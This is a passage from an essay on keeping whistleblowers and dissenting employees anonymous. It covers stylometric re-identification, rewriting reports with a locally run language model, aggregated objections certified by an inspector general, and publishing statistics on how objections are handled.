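Removing a sender's name protects them only if nobody can work out who they are. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), Narayanan and colleagues tried to match anonymous posts to their authors among 100,000 blogs using only writing style. Their software identified the right blog in more than 20 per cent of cases and ranked it among the top 20 candidates in about 35 per cent. An employer with a few thousand staff and years of their emails has an easier search and could use much better software.

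Suppose an airline with 2,000 pilots wants to know who sent a critical report. Writing style might rule out all but 1 in 100 of the innocent pilots, which leaves about 20. The route and month in the report might rule out all but 1 in 50, which leaves about 40. If the two clues are independent, only about 0.4 innocent pilots will match both, so the airline may well find the author. If it picks the wrong person, a pilot who never complained may lose a promotion.

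The recipient could have a language model rewrite each report in a standard style before anyone else reads it. The model would have to run on the recipient's own computers, since sending the original to an outside company would create another copy. An analyst should compare the two versions, because a small change of wording could change which runway a report is about. Rewriting also can't hide who sent a report if it includes a fact that only one person knew. Lermen and colleagues' AI agent apparently identified some scientists even from redacted interviews. Employers can defeat most technical protections if they try hard enough, so the law should forbid them from trying to identify senders as well as from punishing them.

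Anonymity also makes it hard to show how many people agree. An independent office, such as an inspector general, could check that 20 different diplomats had signed a cable and tell the Secretary of State only their number and broad experience. This would show the strength of a joint objection without circulating the names. It would work badly in an embassy with four political officers, where the signers would be easy to guess. Readers might also take the objection less seriously than one from a colleague they know, since Nemeth's participants responded best to a dissenter they thought sincere.

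The office could also publish how many objections it received, how many got an answer on time and how many led to a change. Setting targets for these numbers would be a mistake, because officials could meet them by fixing trivial problems, much as Beijing's neighbourhood offices can plead for good ratings. Publishing a few rejected objections in full, with the reasons for rejecting them, would let outsiders judge whether serious objections were being considered.
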